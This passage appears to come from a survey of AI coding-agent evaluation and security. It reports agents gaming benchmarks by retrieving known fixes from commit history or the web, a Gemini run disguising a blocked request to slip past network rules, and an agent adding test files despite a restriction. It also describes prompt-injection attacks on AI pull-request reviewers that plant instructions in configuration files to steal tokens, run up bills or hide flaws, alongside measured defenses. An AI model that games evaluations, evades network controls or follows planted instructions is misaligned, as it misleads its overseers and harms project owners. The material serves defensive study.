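Separate grading doesn't help if the agent can look up the answer. The real fix for the February 29 task is in the library's later commits, which a container image may include, and in a GitHub pull request, which an agent with internet access can find. Wang and colleagues recount that the makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from commit history.

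Cursor, which makes a coding agent and its own model, Composer, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix for a SWE-bench Pro task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read 731 runs without knowing which had passed. The auditor judged that the model found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the Git history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

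Cursor then built a strict harness that replaces the Git history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original history only for scoring. A proxy blocks all network traffic except to approved package registries.

| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
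| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Cursor has an interest in the outcome because it promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the company is less likely to have arranged the comparison in its own favor. Some of the leakage through Git history came from old container images, and SWE-bench has since removed later commits from its images.

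Another team released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code hosts, hides test files and revises 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Those 15 give a rough idea of how many results change for other reasons, such as chance.

### What a gap says about intent

The gap between standard and strict scores understates how often a model copies the fix. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, but its strict score was only 14 points lower than its standard score. This suggests it could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix.

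Dan and colleagues similarly found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. In both cases, copying seems to have decided the result for only about a quarter to a third of the tasks where it occurred.

A gap also doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat. A developer with a bug in an old version of a library would sensibly check whether a newer version fixes it, and an agent may do the same if nobody has forbidden it. Jain also reports more attempts to game the benchmark when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

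Rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 (about 5%) contacted a code host. Cursor's auditor saw Opus 4.8 find the fix online in 57% of runs. Because the models, prompts and tools all differed, these figures don't measure how honest each model is.

An agent can also contaminate its grade without trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then added a file to the project's test directory to reproduce the bug. The file could have affected the grade even if its only purpose was to help diagnose the problem.

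Individual runs can give stronger evidence of intent. In one run that Dan and colleagues examined, Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to its model provider, the only destination its container could reach. The network rules blocked the request, but the disguise is hard to explain as ordinary research.

Evaluators don't have to judge an agent's intent if the harness removes the answer from its environment. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead describes a rule against certain commands that read the commit history. If an agent's configuration can't block these commands completely, the evaluators fail any otherwise successful run whose record contains one. This could penalize an agent that read an old commit for harmless background. Removing the later commits from the image avoids this problem, as long as network access is also blocked.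 None of these measures prevents a model from reproducing a fix that was in its training data.

### When the grader is a model

Some benchmarks use a model to judge answers that fixed rules can't easily score. An agent can then use its answer to address the judge. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the grading instructions. Wang and colleagues found that an answer written as guidance for the judge could change the verdict.

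Privilege separation helps less for a benchmark's judge than for a code reviewer. Running the judge without tools or keys protects everything except the score, which is what the attacker wants to control. Limiting the judge's output to "pass" or "fail" doesn't solve this, because the attacker only needs to change that one word.

Wang and colleagues' checklist recommends clearly marking where the submission begins and ends, and removing any text in it that looks like instructions. Removing that text could damage honest code, since comments and error messages often contain instructions for people. The checklist also suggests having the judge assess specific claims or actions taken from the submission, and comparing its scores with rule-based checks. These last two steps seem more useful for code, especially if a failed test always outweighs a favorable score from the judge.

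Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks using audits that relied heavily on models. Engineers checked the 200 tasks the audits flagged and rejected the flags on 45. Cursor's figure of 63% also depends on a model's judgment of what each agent was doing.

Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by using only programmed checks, which limits their benchmark to requirements that a program can verify. Houlamy and colleagues think a model that reads an agent's transcript would be useful, because it could have spotted the three faked implementations. They would let the model's findings inform a person's decision but never change a verdict automatically, since the agent writes the transcript and could mislead the model.

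## How well the defenses worked in live tests

Isbarov and colleagues got an AI reviewer to overlook a flaw in a security module by adding a `CLAUDE.md` to the pull request. That was one of 11 attacks they ran with GitInject, a tool that tests AI agents on GitHub instead of in a simulation. GitInject creates a temporary public repository, adds a workflow with its source files and secrets, plants the attack, and triggers the event that starts the workflow. When the workflow finishes, it records the outcome and deletes the repository.

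The researchers tested five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so they tested 23 pairs of attack and workflow, running each pair five times on each model they chose for it. The attack succeeded in 15 of the 23 pairs.

| What the attacker wanted | Pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A credential | 5 of 10 |
| A review that overlooks a flaw | 5 of 6 |
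| A list of the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| A large model bill for the owner | 4 of 4 |

Where possible, GitInject judged success from the state of the repository, for example by checking whether a token appeared in a comment. A planted instruction can't influence that check. An overlooked flaw leaves no such trace in the repository, so a Gemini model compared each review with a set of criteria, and the researchers checked all its verdicts by hand.

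A pair counts as a success if the attack worked on any of the models tested, so the total of 15 overstates how vulnerable the newer models are. Without the billing attacks and two pairs that the researchers tried only on the older GPT-4o mini, 17 pairs remain. On the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only three of those 17 succeeded, all through Google's `GEMINI.md`.

### The same instruction in two places

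Isbarov and colleagues planted matching instructions in a pull request's text and in an agent configuration file. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the billing attack.

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Agent configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
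| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the text, but seven followed both instructions in the configuration file. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted every attack in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, resisted only the instructions in the text. The researchers can't tell whether capability, training or the vendors' own prompts explain the difference. Two configuration-file attacks per model are also too few to establish a trend, so a maintainer can't assume that the next model will be safe.

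Gemini CLI removes Google's model key from the environment of the commands it starts, but its own process keeps a copy. All three Gemini models recovered that copy in every run when a malicious request to do so was in the configuration file, `GEMINI.md`, but in no run when the same request was in the pull request's description. Removing the key from the environment therefore protected it only when the model refused to recover the remaining copy.

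The exact wording of the attacks mattered little. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten new versions of each of two attacks for the configuration file, and ten more of each for the pull request's text, then tried them all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in the configuration file worked, and all 20 in the pull request's text failed.

They also tried the same two attacks on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, using review workflows they had written around Claude Code. Each figure is the number of successes in five runs.

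| Attack | Location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlook a flaw | `CLAUDE.md` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Overlook a flaw | Pull request text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token | `CLAUDE.md` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token | Pull request text | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The configuration file worked on all three platforms, which makes sense because the attack depends on what the checkout copies and not on any GitHub feature. On Hugging Face, the text alone was enough to steal a token. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't test this. They didn't use GitLab's own AI product, Duo, so the results don't cover it.

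### What each defense stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defenses against the nine of the 11 attacks that arrive through a pull request. To measure how much each defense reduced the reviewer's usefulness, they also gave it five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
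| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout credentials not saved | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent's tools restricted | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Unsaved credentials, restricted tools and no Markdown | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The same three measures plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

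**Not saving the checkout credentials** takes one line in the workflow file. It keeps the checkout step from leaving the job token on disk, which stops three of the four credential thefts. The fourth still works because it can take the Gemini key, which the checkout step never handled. This is the only defense in the table without a tradeoff, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI reviewer.

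**Restricting the agent's tools** means removing its access to shell commands. This stops all four thefts, which relied on those commands. It doesn't prove that the agent has no other way to reach a key, and an agent that can still write files might create one that a later step runs. The restriction also blocks the one ordinary task that needs a shell.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stops all six attacks that use a configuration file. It doesn't stop the two attacks in the pull request's text or the billing attack. Loading configuration from the base branch should stop the same six, but the researchers didn't test this.

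With these three measures combined, the only attacks that still succeed are the billing attack and one that uses the pull request's text to persuade the reviewer to overlook a flaw. Restricting tools makes one ordinary task fail, as does removing Markdown. The combination also makes only one fail, so it is presumably the same task each time.

**An author filter** checks the contributor's relationship to the project and doesn't start the agent for outsiders. It stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. Isbarov and colleagues attribute this result to their test suite, not to the defense. The filter doesn't protect against a hostile configuration file that a maintainer has already merged. How much legitimate work it blocks depends on who contributes. It failed only one of five ordinary tasks in the test, but on the date-parsing library it would stop the agent from reviewing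 any outside pull request, which is what the maintainers added it to do.

None of these configurations adds a stronger sandbox, a credential proxy or a separate job for posting comments, so the table shows only what a maintainer can achieve with workflow settings. A credential proxy in its own container would probably have stopped the theft of the Gemini key.

### A pull request that runs up the bill

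A "denial of wallet" attack makes the owner pay for useless model calls. It worked on all four agents. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which had refused every other attack. The model probably complied because the attack only required it to do more of its normal work, without breaking a rule.

GitHub allows up to 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, or about 22,100 tokens (the units in which providers bill) for Opus 4.7. The attacker fills that space and asks for a very long answer, which reached the 32,000-token limit in the test. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a single exchange would cost $0.91. The total came to $1.11 because Claude Code Action resends the whole conversation at every step, so the owner pays for the long description several times. A run in which the model refused still cost $0.32.

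The researchers project that a hundred such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111, and the attacker would need only a GitHub account. That expense would be a nuisance for a company but could exhaust a volunteer project's monthly budget. Restricting tools doesn't help, because the model call itself incurs the cost. A size check before the call limits the cost of each pull request but also rejects large legitimate ones. A spending cap on the credential proxy would limit the total, but an attacker who used up the cap would leave honest contributors without a review.

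### A reviewer persuaded to overlook a flaw

Four of the nine pull request attacks are meant to keep a finding out of the review. Isolation has almost no effect on them, as with the security module. Neither leaving credentials unsaved nor restricting tools stopped any of the four.

Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment but not merge. In the defense table, all nine attacks still work under this setting, because an agent can leak a token, run up a bill or write a misleading review without merging anything. A person now has to merge the flawed code, but that person sees the same misleading review. The setting therefore protects only maintainers who would read the code anyway instead of relying on the review.

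An attacker doesn't need to give the reviewer instructions. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed real fixes for known vulnerabilities and submitted the results as pull requests with 15 kinds of misleading description. They tested eight reviewers on 1,062 of these, keeping only pull requests that at least one of two small models had approved, so the results overstate how often a reviewer would fail on an ordinary sample.

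Reviewers were most often fooled by claims they couldn't check, such as that the team had already approved the change or that another package required it. The weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests with such claims. Reviewers more easily caught false claims that the diff contradicted, such as a mention of new tests that weren't there. A reviewer based on GLM-5 approved some changes when the description claimed prior approval, but rejected more than 80% of those same changes when they came with a different description. Reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best overall.

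Some of the arguments that persuaded AI reviewers look absurd to a person. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) describes a pull request that included a formal mathematical "proof" that bypassing an authorization check was impossible, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an attacking agent respond to the reviewer's comments over up to five rounds. The attacker fixes the problems the reviewer raises but keeps the code exploitable in another way. For example, in a package that serves files over the web, the reviewer objected that a request could reach files outside the permitted directory. The attacker added the missing check and got approval, but the server still followed symbolic links out of the directory.

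Each review ran in a fresh, isolated session with only the pull request's code and public discussion. The researchers used 159 known vulnerabilities and counted a success only if the reviewer approved code on which an exploit still ran.

| What the attacker could change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Title and description | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Code | 20.8% | 15.7% |
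| Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | Not tested |

The attacker had a working exploit from the start, so these figures measure how well the defenses worked against a determined person who knew the flaw, not against a typical bad contribution. But a project most needs its reviewer to stop this kind of attacker.

The reviewer's explanations helped the attacker. When the reviewer gave only a verdict, without an explanation or location, the success rate against Sonnet 5 fell from 20.8% to 11.9%. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the details once a security problem appears. That would also hurt honest contributors. In an earlier study they cite, a coding agent repaired 21% of rejected patches when given an explanation, compared with 8% without one.

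### Second reviewers and human checks

Gong and colleagues took the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5 and let the attacker try again against stricter reviews. The original reviews had cost $12 in total.

| Stricter review | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A different model, Fable 5.1, with the same prompt | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis, which scans code for known kinds of flaw | 20 | $50 |
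| A new check of the whole diff in every round | 22 | $53 |
| A check that the change removes the underlying cause | 23 | $52 |
| A run of the known exploit before approval | 29 | $73 |

The check for the underlying cause costs about $1.60 per pull request, compared with $0.36 for the original review. None of the stricter reviews rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes. Running the exploit is an idealized case, because a project facing a new vulnerability won't have an exploit to run.

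The four realistic reviews caught different attacks, and together they caught 30 of the 33. This is evidence for using varied checks rather than one stronger model, but nobody tested the combination against an attacker who could read all four sets of comments. Gong and colleagues also didn't repeat the original review on the 33 attacks. Models vary from run to run, so repeating it might also have caught some of them.

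There is less evidence on human checks. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow run before it starts. Refusing a run prevents all of the attacks, but once approved, the agent runs as it would have without the check. The check therefore helps only if the maintainer first looks for planted instructions, including in configuration files, which means doing part of the review before the agent does. Isbarov and colleagues gave no success rate for this control because it changes the service from automatic review to review on request.

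None of these studies measured how often a person catches what an AI reviewer missed. People can also be talked out of a correct objection. Melo and colleagues cite a case in which a human reviewer worried that a change would leak sensitive data, but the project dismissed the concern after the developer said the design was deliberate.

### Why simulators get different results

Much research on prompt injection uses simulators, which replace an agent's tools with stand-ins that return prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of them (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with live runs. They wrote ten attack tasks and combined them with five models and two jobs (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build). They call each combination a channel, and all three simulators could represent 69 of the channels.

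On GitHub, 14 of the 69 channels succeeded. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14 (71.4%). The simulated shell returned nothing or an error when the agent looked for a token that the checkout step would have saved on a real runner, so the attack appeared to fail even if the model was willing to carry it out.

Simulators can also overstate what works. Two of the ten tasks worked in simulation but failed on GitHub. One failed because the sandbox had removed the job token from the command's environment, and the other because the network rules blocked the outgoing connection. These failures are among the few live measurements that directly support removing credentials and controlling outgoing connections.

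The 71.4% miss rate doesn't show how often simulators would miss attacks in general. The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because they depend on things that exist only on a real runner, so a high miss rate was almost certain. With only 14 successes, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 45% to 88%. The comparison does show why simulators miss attacks that depend on a real runner.

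A live run takes one to two minutes, which is slow for testing many attacks, so GitInject can also rebuild a workflow's prompt on the researcher's computer and test the model directly in under five seconds. The researchers used this to develop an attack and then confirmed it on GitHub. A maintainer could do the same, as long as they judge a defense by the live results.

### How far the results reach

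On GitHub, every attack gave the same result in all five of its runs on a given model. With only five runs, though, an attack that always failed could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that always worked could have a rate as low as 56.6%.

The tested workflows also differ from what some projects run. Google's published example uses the `pull_request` trigger, but the researchers switched it to `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning. Without that change, a pull request from a fork could not have reached the Gemini key. The other GitHub workflows kept their vendors' settings. The vendors may have changed their products since the tests.

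*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organizers simulated or prepared many of the tools' responses. The 41 scenarios included 15 for coding agents, some of them modeled on pull request reviews. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer.

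Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time against coding agents and 4.82% of the time against agents that use other tools. These rates are probably higher than in real attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest rate, in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

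The competition used models from 2025, and later ones can be much harder to fool. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally fooled. GitInject's perfectly consistent results may therefore be unusual, which is another reason not to treat five failed attempts as proof of safety.

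Attacks also carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers publicly released 95 attacks, all collected from Qwen3 VL and chosen because they had failed on every closed model. A reviewer built on one of those closed models would therefore pass a test that used the published attacks, but its maintainer would learn nothing about how it handles stronger ones.
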